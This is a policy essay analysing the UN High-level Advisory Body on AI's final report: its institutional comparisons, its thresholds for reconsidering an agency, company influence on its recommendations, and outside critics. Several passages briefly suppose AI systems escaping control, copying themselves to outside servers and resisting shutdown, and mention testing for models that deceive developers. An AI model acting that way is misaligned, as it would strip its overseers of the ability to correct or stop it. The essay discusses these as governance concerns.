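The members considered the nuclear comparison first. Under agreements with 182 states, the IAEA combines inspections and monitoring with the threat of action by the Security Council. The members doubted that this approach would work for AI. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and processes, and governments control much of the equipment, whereas "AI" covers a wide range of technologies and companies hold many of the most powerful systems. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, while a weapon that uses AI might be both cheap and easy to conceal.

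This argument is convincing for AI in general but less so for the most advanced models. The members themselves noted that advanced systems were becoming more expensive and were "arguably the most important to control". They also cited a 2021 figure that two countries had half of the world's largest data centres. Inspectors looking for new frontier models would therefore have had fairly few sites to visit.

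The comparison works less well once a model exists. A thief can copy a model while its owner keeps the original, and can pass the copy on to any number of people. The members also pointed out that the cost of a given system falls over time, so many more companies may be able to build a model in a few years that only a few can build today. An agency could perhaps have overseen the training of each new generation of models, but it would have had much more trouble with the older ones.

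Nuclear governance also links development to safety. Countries that accept IAEA safeguards can get help with nuclear energy, farming and medicine. The members thought a future mechanism for AI might similarly include pooled research and shared benefits "as part of the bargain". For now, they recommended the benefits without the safeguards. This was easier for governments to accept, but it would leave a later agency with less to offer poorer countries in return for their support. It is unclear how well such a bargain would work for AI, since the countries that host the leading companies do not need a UN fund's help.

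Aviation secures compliance differently. Experts from industry and government write ICAO's standards, and countries enforce them by restricting access to their markets. As a result, a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Under a similar system for AI, a group of countries could refuse to let companies sell models that had not passed agreed tests. A developer who wanted to sell there would have to run the tests, even if its own government did not require them. This would give countries with no AI companies of their own some power over frontier risk.

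The members objected that aviation technology is well established and that civil aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones. Restricting sales would also do nothing about a dangerous model that a company used only in its own laboratory.

The members' examples from finance were the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The task force reviews countries' performance and damages the reputation of those that fall short. The board warns governments about problems that could spread. Both started with a small group of rich or large economies. A similar body for AI could have started without all 193 Member States, but it would have had the representation problem that the members criticised in other initiatives.

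Biology may offer the most relevant precedent for dealing with loss of control over AI, although the members gave it only a few sentences. In 1975, limits on gene-splicing research matched the level of containment to an experiment's estimated risk, and in effect ruled out some high-risk experiments that scientists could not be sure of containing. An equivalent rule for AI would bar developers from building a system unless they could show how they would contain it. The members did not spell out such a rule, but they wrote that AI research might one day need a "red line" comparable to the restrictions on human cloning.

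The members themselves concluded from the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board that severe risks often require global coordination, both to monitor them and to act on them. Together, their examples are a good argument against copying any one agency but a much weaker argument for having no agency at all.

### Watching for a threat

The members acknowledged the main danger of their approach: because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge could mean that "any response will come too late". They proposed regular scientific assessments and policy dialogue to ensure that the world was not taken by surprise. Member States could then decide whether to begin a formal process.

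An early warning from the scientific panel would help only if governments could act on it in time, and the members had estimated in 2023 that enforcement and verification would take more than three years to set up. If the panel had warned in January 2025 that developers would be able to build an uncontrollable system within two years, and governments had agreed to create an agency that same month, the agency would still have been unfinished when the system arrived.

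The monitoring arrangements were also rather thin, since companies and governments would share information only if they wanted to. The members suggested that the panel commission research on the need for an agency as part of its quarterly digests, although under their first recommendation those digests were to cover the Sustainable Development Goals.

The members could have recommended easier ways to save time than opening an agency, such as asking governments to draft a treaty in advance, name officials to contact in an emergency, or agree on what evidence would start negotiations. They did propose that the AI office begin with risk thresholds, and they noted that formal safety standards could later give an agency something to verify. Both steps would have been useful preparation, but they would not have obliged anyone to act once a model crossed a threshold.

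### The triggers and the record in 2026

The members named three possible thresholds for reconsidering an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence", which the members wrote was not present in the systems of 2024

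They did not set a test or a number for any of these, or make anyone responsible for deciding when one had been met. The consequences are also uncertain. If risks become more acute, the calculations about an agency "may change" according to the executive summary, but "will change" according to the main text.

The threshold for uncontrollable systems depends on the word "prospect". On a loose reading, it had been met before the members wrote it, because they had already declined in the interim report to rule out AI escaping control. On a strict reading, governments would need proof that a developer was about to build such a system, and by then there might be little time left. A useful threshold would lie between the two. It could be a test in which a model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down.

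Traceability would matter if, for example, someone downloaded an open model, modified it, and ran it on rented computers under a false name. If the model then emptied people's bank accounts, investigators might never find out who was responsible. But this could happen with a fairly ordinary model, so it would be as much a reason for better record-keeping as for an agency. The members suggested elsewhere that the policy dialogue could discuss requiring every system to be traceable to someone legally responsible for it.

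Superintelligence is the hardest of the three to apply because the members did not define it. A system might be far better than any human expert at mathematics and still be poor at running a business, so governments that wanted to delay could point to something it did badly.

In July 2026, Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the new Scientific Panel, warned that the risks were already too high. The Advisory Body's members had hoped a warning would come from roughly that source, but they had not specified what should happen next.

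Guterres had also become more insistent. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked Member States to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He warned that AI's dangers were becoming increasingly clear, and suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His deadline of about a year was much shorter than the members' estimate for monitoring and verification, which are close to independent oversight. They had put these among the slowest parts of the system to build and expected them to take more than three years.

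The nuclear comparison also returned in September 2026, when a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

This shows that senior figures at the UN, and at least one person hoping to lead it, no longer thought monitoring was enough. It does not prove that AI had crossed one of the three thresholds, and the members' wording is too vague to settle the question.

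A UN agency still faced a political obstacle. The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. In September, President Trump had brought top executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on companies regulating themselves. If the United States preferred that approach, a UN agency would have had great difficulty getting access to the companies it most needed to inspect.

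## What the report says about AI companies

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI criticised AI companies quite harshly in its final report but recommended almost nothing that would require them to change. If members from companies softened the text, they did so in the recommendations and left most of the criticism unchanged.

### Criticism of companies

The members wrote that AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone". They complained that companies and governments can often choose whether to comply with AI principles, and that nobody holds decision-makers accountable for deploying systems they do not understand. They objected that a handful of companies, mainly multinationals, had too much of the wealth and made too many of the decisions, and wrote in the executive summary that this concentration of decision-making "cannot be justified". Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which each had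 an executive on the body, are obvious examples of the companies they meant.

The members thought hype about AI helped the largest companies at the expense of policymakers and the public. They noted that fundamental research had moved into companies, partly because of the cost of compute, and that financial interests might now determine what researchers studied. They called the market for training data a "wild west" where one operating principle was to "grab what you can and hide it in opaque algorithms". They also criticised exclusive data contracts, citing a warning from the United Kingdom's competition regulator.

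The report describes companies' voluntary commitments on deepfakes, such as labelling fake images, as "important first steps" that do not reduce the risk enough, and says binding commitments are necessary. This passage is in a box summarising ideas from the expert sessions on society, so it may reflect the participants' views more than the members' own. The same box includes a request that companies leave addictive personalised features out of their products.

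The members also wanted a system that "engages stakeholders without being captured by them", and a data framework that commercial interests could not take over. They gave few details of how to achieve this. For example, the global fund would accept contributions from companies, and companies would have seats on the board that oversaw it.

The report's harsh passages about AI companies are good evidence that companies did not run the whole process, since an executive with full control of the text would probably not have left them all in. But they are only weak evidence that companies had no influence on the recommendations, because criticism does a company little harm if no duty follows from it, and the decision rule did not require any member to endorse every sentence.

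### What the recommendations ask of companies

None of the report's seven recommendations would place a binding duty on AI developers. Sharing information about AI incidents would be voluntary and limited to those that had stretched or overwhelmed state agencies. For example, it would not cover a case in which a company lost control of a model in its own laboratory and shut it down the same day.

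Companies would also gain some influence. They would take part in the policy dialogue and the standards exchange, and could host fellows from the training network. They could give the fund computing time or models instead of money.

Such gifts would not greatly burden the largest companies. Microsoft provided $4.7 billion in grants and discounted software and services in a single year, its vice president for UN affairs, Sharrock, wrote in *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly* (September 2024). That is more than four times the members' highest estimate of what the whole fund would need annually. Discounting software costs Microsoft much less than giving the same sum in cash, and it brings in users who may pay full price later. Giving through the fund could also bring in new users.

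The data framework would create no new rights over data and would leave competition policy to national and regional authorities. But the members also wanted it to give start-ups easier access to training data and to limit further concentration. This recommendation does not suit every company, because Google and OpenAI would face more competitors if it worked.

The members did support binding rules in other parts of the report. Besides the passage on deepfakes and the proposal for compulsory assessments of AI's effects on children, they wrote that states should require weapons manufacturers to carry out legal and technical reviews of military AI. In a box on open-source AI, they asked for "binding norms" for developers and designers. They evidently didn't think their mandate ruled out such requests. But they put them in boxes and made none of the proposed bodies responsible for following them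 up.

### Licences, liability, audits and limits on training

The members mentioned most of the stricter ways to regulate AI companies in their interim or final report, but recommended none of them. The table compares what they wrote in the interim report, the final report's discussion, and the seven recommendations.

| Possible duty | Interim report | Final report's discussion | Seven recommendations |
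|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before releasing a model | Named in a diagram of approaches | No proposal | None |
| Liability for harm | Listed under enforcement, more than three years away | Named in a diagram of functions | None |
| Independent audits | "Auditability" named in a diagram | Audits of training data that developers disclose | None |
| Limits on development | Models sorted by risk, up to "untenable" | Ban on uncontrollable systems as a topic for debate | None |
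| Incident reports | Global capacity to monitor and report | Possible task for a later agency | Voluntary sharing |

A licence requirement would have been the greatest change for companies, because developers would have needed permission before releasing a model. The interim report's diagram shows that the members knew of the idea, but not that they supported it. The audits in the final report are a much weaker measure and would depend on what developers chose to disclose. If a company kept its training data secret, auditors could not examine it.

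The members did not propose limiting the compute a company could use for training, or requiring special permission for models above a certain size. They came closest with the possible ban on uncontrollable systems.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had been firmer about companies in its interim report. The members wrote that in many countries governance could amount to "self-policing" by those who build and use AI, and added, "This must change." They said "binding norms enforced by member states" were needed so that public interests would prevail over private ones. They also wanted arrangements with companies that would give researchers access to information.

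The executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony were members when both reports came out. If they wanted to keep binding rules out of the text, they failed in December 2023. They may have objected more strongly once the rules had to be turned into concrete proposals, but governments had the same reason to become more cautious.

### Sources linked to members

Some of the final report's evidence comes from people or organisations with ties to the members. In the box on economics, the members cited a *Foreign Affairs* article by Manyika, their co-chair, and the economist Michael Spence to support the claim that AI could raise productivity in many sectors, in both richer and poorer countries. The article appeared on 24 October 2023, two days before the launch of the Advisory Body. The footnote does not mention that Manyika was co-chair.

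The figures on funding for the Sustainable Development Goals come from McKinsey, Manyika's former employer. They cover foundation grants and private investment in 9,000 companies whose work relates to the goals. Companies in low- and middle-income countries received 25 per cent of the private investment, but over 90 per cent of that went to China. The other developing countries had 7 per cent of the companies and received 3 per cent of the funding.

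In the box on science, the members cited two papers on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and a study from the same company on the discovery of new materials. The box on open-source AI includes a chart that ranks AI systems by how open they are, with several Google systems at the closed end. The chart is by Irene Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, where Rajani had also worked. It suits Hugging Face, which hosts open models, much better than it suits Google, so the company members did not all have the same interests.

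The drafters evidently knew the cited work and thought it worth using, but the citations don't show who suggested it, and Manyika may not have written any of the economics box. Some of the choices need no special explanation. AlphaFold, for example, would appear in almost any list of AI's scientific successes, and two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the month after the final report came out.

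The McKinsey figures support the case for helping poorer countries and are not evidence against regulation. The members' reliance on their own colleagues' work would be more suspicious if it supported a disputed claim that favoured companies. The economics box is not entirely favourable to the industry either. In it, the members also cited the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund on employment, and warned that women might be at greater risk of losing their jobs in some sectors. The box's most promotional claim, that generative AI "is breaking the trend of slow adoption", has no footnote.

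The report's citations may have slightly affected its tone. Much of its evidence for AI's benefits comes from people who build AI or have worked for companies that do, whereas its criticism of data contracts relies on a competition regulator. The report should have included a disclosure when it cited a co-chair's article, but removing the article would not change any of the seven recommendations.

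### What companies asked for

At least one company with a member on the body, OpenAI, had publicly asked for more than the report recommends. In spring 2023, three of its founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). OpenAI risked little by proposing an agency that would take years to create, but the proposal still makes it harder to argue that companies simply wanted no agency.

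Six months before the final report, the Carnegie article also described how the search for a single institution had faded in less than a year, because the problems were too varied and involved too many parties. So when the members decided against an agency, they were following a wider change of opinion among people who worked on AI governance.

Microsoft's position was closer to the final report's. Sharrock wrote that the company supported a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and benefits, rules that work together across borders, and "inclusive progress". The report's scientific panel, standards exchange and training network would each serve one of these aims, and none would require Microsoft to do anything before releasing a model.

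Microsoft had also published a book on international institutions, *Global Governance* (2024), in May, while the members were still at work. It combines outside experts' views with the company's own. Crampton, a member of the Advisory Body, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, introduced an updated edition four days after the final report came out. In their introduction, Smith and Crampton (2024) reported that experts wanted to base policy on strong science and close gaps where policymaking had "got ahead of the science". This is a good argument for a scientific panel, but a company could also use it to delay rules until the science is settled.

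Microsoft's book *Global Governance* and the final report draw on many of the same examples. The final report's box of lessons from past institutions covers six bodies that are also in the book: the climate panel, ICAO, the IAEA, CERN, the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force. The members had already named all six in the interim report, five months before the first edition of the book, so the overlap does not show that Crampton brought her employer's ideas into the report.

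*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), a paper that first appeared in July 2023, makes the same comparisons, drawing on ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force and CERN. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote it with academics. Company researchers therefore helped shape the discussion that the members joined, but they did so in public and before the body existed.

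Business groups also responded to the interim report. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) reported that it had asked for a "risk-based approach" to possible harms and emphasised AI's promise for development. Such an approach would set stricter rules for a system that diagnoses cancer than for one that recommends films. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) filed comments on 28 March and had recently given the UN similar feedback on the Global Digital Compact.

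According to the final report's summary of the consultations, private-sector respondents wanted comprehensive privacy laws. The members left privacy law to national and regional authorities, so they recommended less regulation on privacy than the companies had requested.

Companies could also reach governments without going through the members. Microsoft answered the UN's public consultation on the Compact, and Sharrock wrote that it was the only private-sector participant to give its views at every opportunity. If Crampton had been removed from the Advisory Body, Microsoft would have lost a seat but would still have had access to the UN.

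### Other reasons for light obligations

The Advisory Body could ask governments to pass laws or negotiate a treaty, but it could not itself impose a duty on any company. A recommendation to regulate companies would therefore also have been a demand on Member States, which had their own reasons to resist.

For example, a company might oppose compulsory incident reports because they would expose its mistakes to customers and courts. A government might oppose them because some incidents would involve its army or police. UN staff might worry that no UN office was ready to receive the reports, or that a dispute would delay the whole document. Any of these objections could have led the drafters to add the same word, "voluntarily".

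Governments also had different reasons to favour light regulation of the industry. The United States and China had leading AI companies to protect. Countries without any might still have wanted those companies to build data centres and train workers there, so they might not have pushed for strict licences.

The terms of reference do not settle the question either. Their clause on industry "prerogatives" probably allowed stronger obligations than the report proposed, since the members could have recommended that states begin negotiating the binding rules that members themselves had requested. Company influence would explain this restraint, but so would reluctant governments and cautious staff.

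Dated drafts with the members' comments would be much better evidence. They could show whether a compulsory duty disappeared after an executive objected to it, which would suggest company influence, or after a briefing for Member States, which would make governments the more likely cause.

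## What members and outside readers said

Several members had published proposals for governing AI before they joined the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, and some spoke about its work while it was under way or afterwards. Without dated drafts, readers have few ways to see whose ideas survived other than comparing those proposals with the final report. Outside readers pointed out weaknesses, and members could respond to those who wrote early enough.

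### Bremmer's plan of August 2023

Bremmer, one of the co-rapporteurs, is the best test case because he had published a detailed plan ten weeks before the launch. He wrote it for *Foreign Affairs* with Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the company Inflection AI. They argued in *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) that technology companies now had powers once reserved for states, so no system of rules could work without the companies.

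| Proposal in August 2023 | The seven recommendations |
|---|---|
| A scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel | Scientific panel |
| Monitoring of advanced chips and data centres in the United States and China, with a third party to police it | None |
| A "Geotechnology Stability Board" that could have dangerous models taken offline | None |
| Companies as signatories to international agreements | Companies join the policy dialogue but sign nothing |
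| A duty on developers to show that a system is safe | None |
| Licences, safety tests and product registration | None |

The report adopted only one of the article's proposals nearly intact, the scientific body. That proposal is also the weakest evidence of Bremmer's influence, because Guterres had named the climate panel as a possible model a month before the article came out.

Bremmer and Suleyman based their proposed stability board on the Financial Stability Board, which was not among the three models Guterres had named. The members cited the Financial Stability Board in their interim report, four months after the article, and again in the final report as a lesson in monitoring severe risks. This is probably the clearest trace of Bremmer's earlier thinking in the text. But the board proposed in the article could have ordered an AI model off the internet. The members dropped such powers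 and presented the idea only as an example for governments to consider if the risks grew.

Bremmer and Suleyman also had doubts about copying nuclear governance. They wrote that private companies control AI systems, that these systems are far easier to copy and steal than nuclear weapons, and that restricting chips does little about models that have already been trained. The members made similar points a year later, but so many people were making them by then that the similarity proves very little.

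Bremmer was no more cautious in public after he joined. In December 2023, the month of the interim report, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote in the International Monetary Fund's magazine that AI might become the first technology able to improve itself. Their article, *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, again called for five guiding principles. In the August article, these were that governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, "impermeable" (without gaps between countries) and targeted at particular risks.

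The Advisory Body also set out five principles, but they differed from Bremmer and Suleyman's. The first was inclusion, and the others were the public interest, shared data, universal and networked governance, and international law. The list left out precaution, which Bremmer and Suleyman had called "the first and perhaps most vital principle" because some of AI's harms might be impossible to reverse.

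Bremmer was plainly bolder in his own writing than the report was. This fits the idea that the mandate and Member States set the report's limits, but the other members may also have disagreed with him. The article he wrote with Suleyman counts against the theory that everyone close to the industry wanted light rules. Suleyman's company had signed voluntary safety pledges, yet the article said they were "no substitute" for binding regulation.

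### OpenAI's agency and Tallinn's pause

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's founders called for a nuclear-style agency and suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Under their plan, companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the agency's likely requirements, individual countries would then impose them, and an international authority would follow.

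None of that is in the seven recommendations, but OpenAI and the members were closer on timing. OpenAI's founders wrote that the world would "eventually" need an agency, and only for systems above a high threshold of capability. They thought models below it should be free of licences and audits, and that the risks of 2023's systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. The members also put off an agency to a later date, and gave signs of superintelligence as one possible reason to reconsider. The bigger difference is that OpenAI described how to prepare for an agency in the meantime, while the members mostly described how to watch for danger.

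All this is much weaker evidence about Murati than about the company. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the proposal and thanked six other people, but Murati was not among them.

Tallinn had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Special*, he discussed what such a pause would achieve, the race between AI companies and his estimate of the chance of a "life-ending catastrophe".

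The final report does not call for a pause, but a six-month pause starting when the letter came out in March 2023 would have ended before the Advisory Body first met. The letter's other requests are therefore a fairer comparison. Its signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm, outside audits and ways to mark AI-generated content. The members discussed marking content in connection with deepfakes, and the fund would pay for testing tools, but they recommended nothing on compute tracking or liability. The closest thing to a pause in the report is a possible ban on uncontrollable systems.

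### Schaake, Birhane and Nelson

In March 2024, Project Syndicate asked Schaake what message she had been stressing in the meetings. She replied that the UN should give new meaning to its Charter, and that it was particularly important to consider the lives and interests of people in the global South (Schaake, 2024). Both themes are prominent in the final report.

Her answer suggests that officials and members from the global South were not the only ones who put development first. Schaake, who is Dutch, worked at Stanford and had made her name in debates about regulating technology, may also have pressed for the global South in the meetings. Asked about divisions between governments, she said that some countries could concentrate on regulation and investment, while many developing countries cared more about access and inclusion. The recommendations serve those developing countries better.

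Schaake's views on companies were tougher than the recommendations. In a book published the same month as the final report, she argued that technology companies had taken over powers that belong to democratic governments. The members made a similar complaint about concentrated decision-making, but they proposed no way to take any of that power back.

In a 2020 essay, Birhane compared the power of Western technology companies in Africa to colonialism. She argued that imported AI often suited African problems badly, held back local products and left the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. The members listed "technological dependency" among the risks of AI and wanted developers to train local models on local data. But the global fund would accept computing time and models from the same large companies. For example, a laboratory in Addis Ababa that built its work on donated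 Google processors would have more computing power but might become more dependent on foreign infrastructure.

Nelson's best-known proposal, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was about individuals. She had led work at the White House on this set of non-binding principles from 2022. Under them, people should have safe systems, protection from discrimination and control over their data. They should also know when an automated system is making a decision about them and be able to turn to a human instead. The members shared the concern with discrimination and based their principles on human rights law, but none of the 24 tasks would help a person get an explanation or a human review after an algorithm refused them a loan.

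The members kept much of the diagnosis in each of these proposals but dropped the remedy, whether the author was most worried about losing control of AI, colonialism or discrimination. This suggests a limit that applied to everybody, such as the mandate or the patience of governments, more than one faction defeating another. But the pattern would also fit company members getting their way, since nearly all the missing remedies would have cost companies money or restricted their freedom.

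### What members said about the work

Co-chair Artigas said that the world needed a global training fund in a 2024 interview with the Portuguese news agency Lusa, before the final report came out (Notícias ao Minuto, *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July*). Her early support makes it a little more likely that the fund was the members' own idea, though she could also have been describing a plan that staff had drafted.

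Rajani published a commentary, *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations* (Rajani, 2024), in *Fortune* on the day of the final report. She wrote that large companies and rich countries had too much of the training data and compute. She cited the report's finding that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country.

She presented the report as being about access and did not mention loss of control or any other extreme risk, although she had led research on AI safety at Hugging Face. Given that background, she probably either thought access was the most important part of the report or expected business readers to care about it. It is also relevant that she ran a start-up by then, because throughout the article she treated start-ups and developing countries as sharing one problem. Both lack compute, but a well-funded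 company in California can buy more of it more easily than a developing country can.

Rajani wrote that members had interviewed experts from start-ups and smaller companies about training data, and that these interviews underlined the need for a neutral international body such as the UN. Small companies that wanted easier access to data may therefore have influenced the data framework. She also listed payment for people who create data among the recommendations. The official text of recommendation 6 does not mention payment, so she may have been drawing on the discussion around it.

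Bremmer's outlet, GZERO Media, summarised all seven recommendations on publication day but did not mention the question of an agency. The news item was short, and a list of recommendations would not normally include something the members had decided against. Still, readers who learned about the report only from GZERO or Rajani would not have known that the members had discussed uncontrollable AI.

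### Signs of disagreement

The members revealed little about their arguments. In the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) wrote that "intense and wide-ranging discussions" had led to broad agreement that the world lacked adequate governance of AI and that the UN had a role to play. This much agreement is unsurprising, since all 39 members had accepted a UN appointment to advise on AI governance.

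The final report is slightly more open in its conclusion, where the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI admitted that "sometimes we hesitated" between what seemed feasible and something more ambitious, and then "resolved to do both". The members did not say which proposals they hesitated over. Judging by the missing agency and the voluntary reporting of incidents, they chose what seemed feasible over what was more ambitious more often than they suggested.

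Manyika gave a more specific account at Davos of a short-lived split over long-term and immediate risks, but he named nobody on either side, and neither did the members in their two reports. They presented disagreement as something the group had overcome together. At the August 2024 press conference, Ndiaye likewise presented the group's variety as an advantage that gave it "unique perspectives", according to the UN transcript.

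### Human rights critics

Outside readers could criticize more freely than members could. One law blog reproduced much of the interim report under the heading *AI governance platitudes and pieties* (2023) but added no other criticism. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, offered more detailed criticism.

In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), Kaye welcomed the members' promise to base AI governance on human rights law but found it strange that they never mentioned the UN's human rights office, which had worked on AI for years and had helped select the members. He thought the office should have a central role and more resources. In the final report, the members named it in a footnote about UN agencies that could contribute to the policy dialogue, but they did not give it the role Kaye wanted.

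The members had complained that a few companies and countries controlled AI, and then recommended "interoperability", meaning national rules that work together across borders. Kaye's sharpest question was why that would help. Compatible rules are convenient for a multinational company, but a country's own rules might protect it better. He was also puzzled that the members had not considered competition law, the usual tool for breaking up concentrated markets.

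A decent defence of interoperability is that it helps small companies. A small firm in Nairobi that sells software in ten African countries would struggle more with ten sets of rules than Google does, because Google can afford the lawyers. The members also hoped that common approaches would stop countries from competing to have the weakest rules. But compatible rules can be lax, and the members did not explain how to ensure that strict ones prevailed.

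The members' response on competition was less substantial. They left the issue to the national and regional authorities that enforce competition law, but they could have asked the UN's trade agency, which has advised governments on that law for decades, to look at AI.

Kaye also thought a forum run purely by states would favour large companies even if they had no seats, because they already have special access to governments. He did not ask for companies to be excluded, but proposed letting civil society groups, academics and technical experts take part as accredited members and even chair new bodies. The advisory body's members gave such groups a part in the policy dialogue and seats on the fund's board, but did not reserve the chair for anyone. A government might object that these groups are unelected, but so are the companies, which would still have other ways of reaching ministers.

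Global Partners Digital had supported the members throughout the process and was disappointed with the result. Its paper, *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), described the final report as more of a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention the interim report had promised. Its main objection was that the members now cared more about getting countries to cooperate than about agreeing on norms, especially human rights standards.

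The organisation also wanted institutions for monitoring risks and harmonising standards to come before wider access to AI, whereas the members planned to recruit the scientific panel and start the fund in the same year. The members' plan is better for most of what the fund would pay for, because a farmer with diseased maize gains nothing by waiting for an international standard. It is harder to defend for powerful open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

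A third worry was that the proposed AI office would concentrate decisions in New York. Many UN agencies and forums have traditionally shared responsibility for digital policy, which gives campaigners many places to make their case, and one central office could be more closed. But attending a dozen forums costs money that a small group in Dhaka may not have. Outreach to civil society groups is also one of the office's three formal tasks, though much would depend on whether the office took their views seriously.

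### Critics who wanted more on extreme risks

Kaye had praised the interim report for concentrating on present harms when so much of the debate was about "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools". But seventeen researchers at Oxford and New York University objected, in the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, that the members had mentioned the threat to humanity's existence only as a concern some people had, and had immediately added that there was debate about whether to assess it.

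They asked for several changes:

- an extended discussion of existential risk
- the precautionary principle as an additional guiding principle
- crisis exercises, for example on a model that copies itself to other data centres
- advance commitments from states on what they would do if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or compute
- a deep dive on existential risk

The members did not hold such a deep dive, and they did not change their five guiding principles. None of the 24 tasks covers crisis exercises or advance commitments. Advance commitments would have been particularly useful because the members' thresholds for reconsidering an agency did not oblige anyone to act.

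In the members' defence, a UN document has to be acceptable to many governments, and experts did disagree about how likely such a catastrophe was. But the researchers had expected this objection, and the members had already answered it themselves by appealing to precaution in their interim report. The researchers also offered a much milder fallback that probably no government would have refused, a statement that very severe and irreversible risks call for more caution than others.

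What the members eventually wrote is closer to Kaye's preference, though there is no sign that he caused the change. Calling a risk science fiction is a weak argument against it. His stronger point was that the members should connect each harm to a law and an institution that could deal with it, which would also have improved their treatment of extreme risks.

The researchers also wanted governments to prepare for AI systems that might be conscious or otherwise deserve moral consideration, and cited a survey in which fewer than one in ten philosophers of mind ruled out consciousness in future AI. They argued that infants, animals and perhaps some future AI systems can benefit from good governance but cannot take part in it. They therefore asked the members to change their first principle, that AI should be governed "by and for the benefit of all", but the members kept the wording.

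Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities such as deceiving their developers, proposed a UN AI Observatory in its submission of 30 March 2024. The observatory would advance the science of testing, link national AI safety institutes, and keep a database of harms and near misses. Companies could report directly to the database, and whistleblowers would have a secure channel.

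The proposal could duplicate existing work, since the OECD already had a database of AI incidents and the safety institutes could talk to each other. Apollo replied, in part, that it expected many countries to still lack strong testing of their own in five years, so somebody would have to share results with them. A health ministry that wanted to use an American model could then learn what British testers had found. This was one of the few proposals that addressed both frontier risk and poorer countries' needs, and the members adopted only small parts of it, such as voluntary incident reporting.

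In August, a month before the final report, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) doubted that one UN panel could do everything and proposed two separate processes. The UN would produce broad reports over several years, reflecting the priorities of many countries, while independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie warned that a purely scientific panel under the UN could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

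The members proposed something in between, a single panel of independent experts under the UN that would report every year on both opportunities and risks. Its advantage is that experts from poorer countries would help assess the dangers instead of receiving an assessment made elsewhere. The members also wanted the panel to draw on other research efforts, so a specialised report could feed into its work. But volunteers covering so many subjects would have little time for the technical detail Carnegie wanted.

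### A case for doing less

Some readers thought the members wanted too much. The trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) argued in April that it was premature to state as a fact that AI's benefits were going mainly to a handful of countries, companies and individuals. She wrote that only rich organisations can afford to develop a new technology at first, but the gains spread once it is in everyone's software. She also pointed to early studies in which AI helped the least experienced workers most.

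Her point about use fairly corrects an argument that was mainly about ownership. The case for helping poorer countries still holds, because someone without electricity or a computer cannot share in those gains. Nordås accepted that infrastructure and skills needed investment, but thought this was true of development in general and that AI was one more reason for it.

Nordås would have left most of the governance to existing UN agencies, each in its own field. The members partly agreed, since they kept their new office small. But her advice relied on a forecast that artificial general intelligence, which she described as AI able to teach itself and do tasks beyond its original training, was "most likely decades away". By the end of 2026, that already looked much too slow. The forecast matters because the health agency can assess a system that reads X-rays, and the intellectual property agency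 can deal with one that composes songs, but no specialised agency has the job of assessing a system that can do both and also write its own software.

Industry associations had asked for rules in proportion to risk, which sounds close to what the safety researchers wanted. The difficulty is deciding who ranks the risks. If companies rank them, or if only harms with a long record count, a danger that has never occurred will rank near the bottom, however severe it would be.

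### The limits of testimony

Apollo's submission described the observatory as a possible "safe harbour" where researchers and governments could discuss the state of the art. Six months later, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that the UN offered a "safe harbour" for researchers to exchange ideas on the "state of the art". The wording is so similar that a drafter probably had the submission to hand, unless both took the phrase from an earlier text. But the Advisory Body left out the observatory and used the phrase in a different proposal. Judging by wording alone would therefore overstate this frontier safety group's influence.

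Readers could also miss a member's influence, because a member could have argued for an idea for months and seen it go into the report in someone else's words. Bremmer may have been responsible for the references to the Financial Stability Board, but a staff member could have added them after reading his article, and other people already knew about the board. The match between his article and the report is some evidence of his influence, because the comparison was fairly distinctive and the dates fit. A shared belief that AI should benefit everyone isn't evidence of influence, because almost all the members would have said the same before they met.

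Members' later accounts have their own bias. The deliberations were closed, so members could choose what to reveal, and those who spoke for the group had reasons to make it look good. Manyika and Artigas chaired it, and Rajani was introducing a report with her name on it to potential customers. A member who had lost an important argument had little to gain from saying so while governments were deciding what to do with the recommendations.

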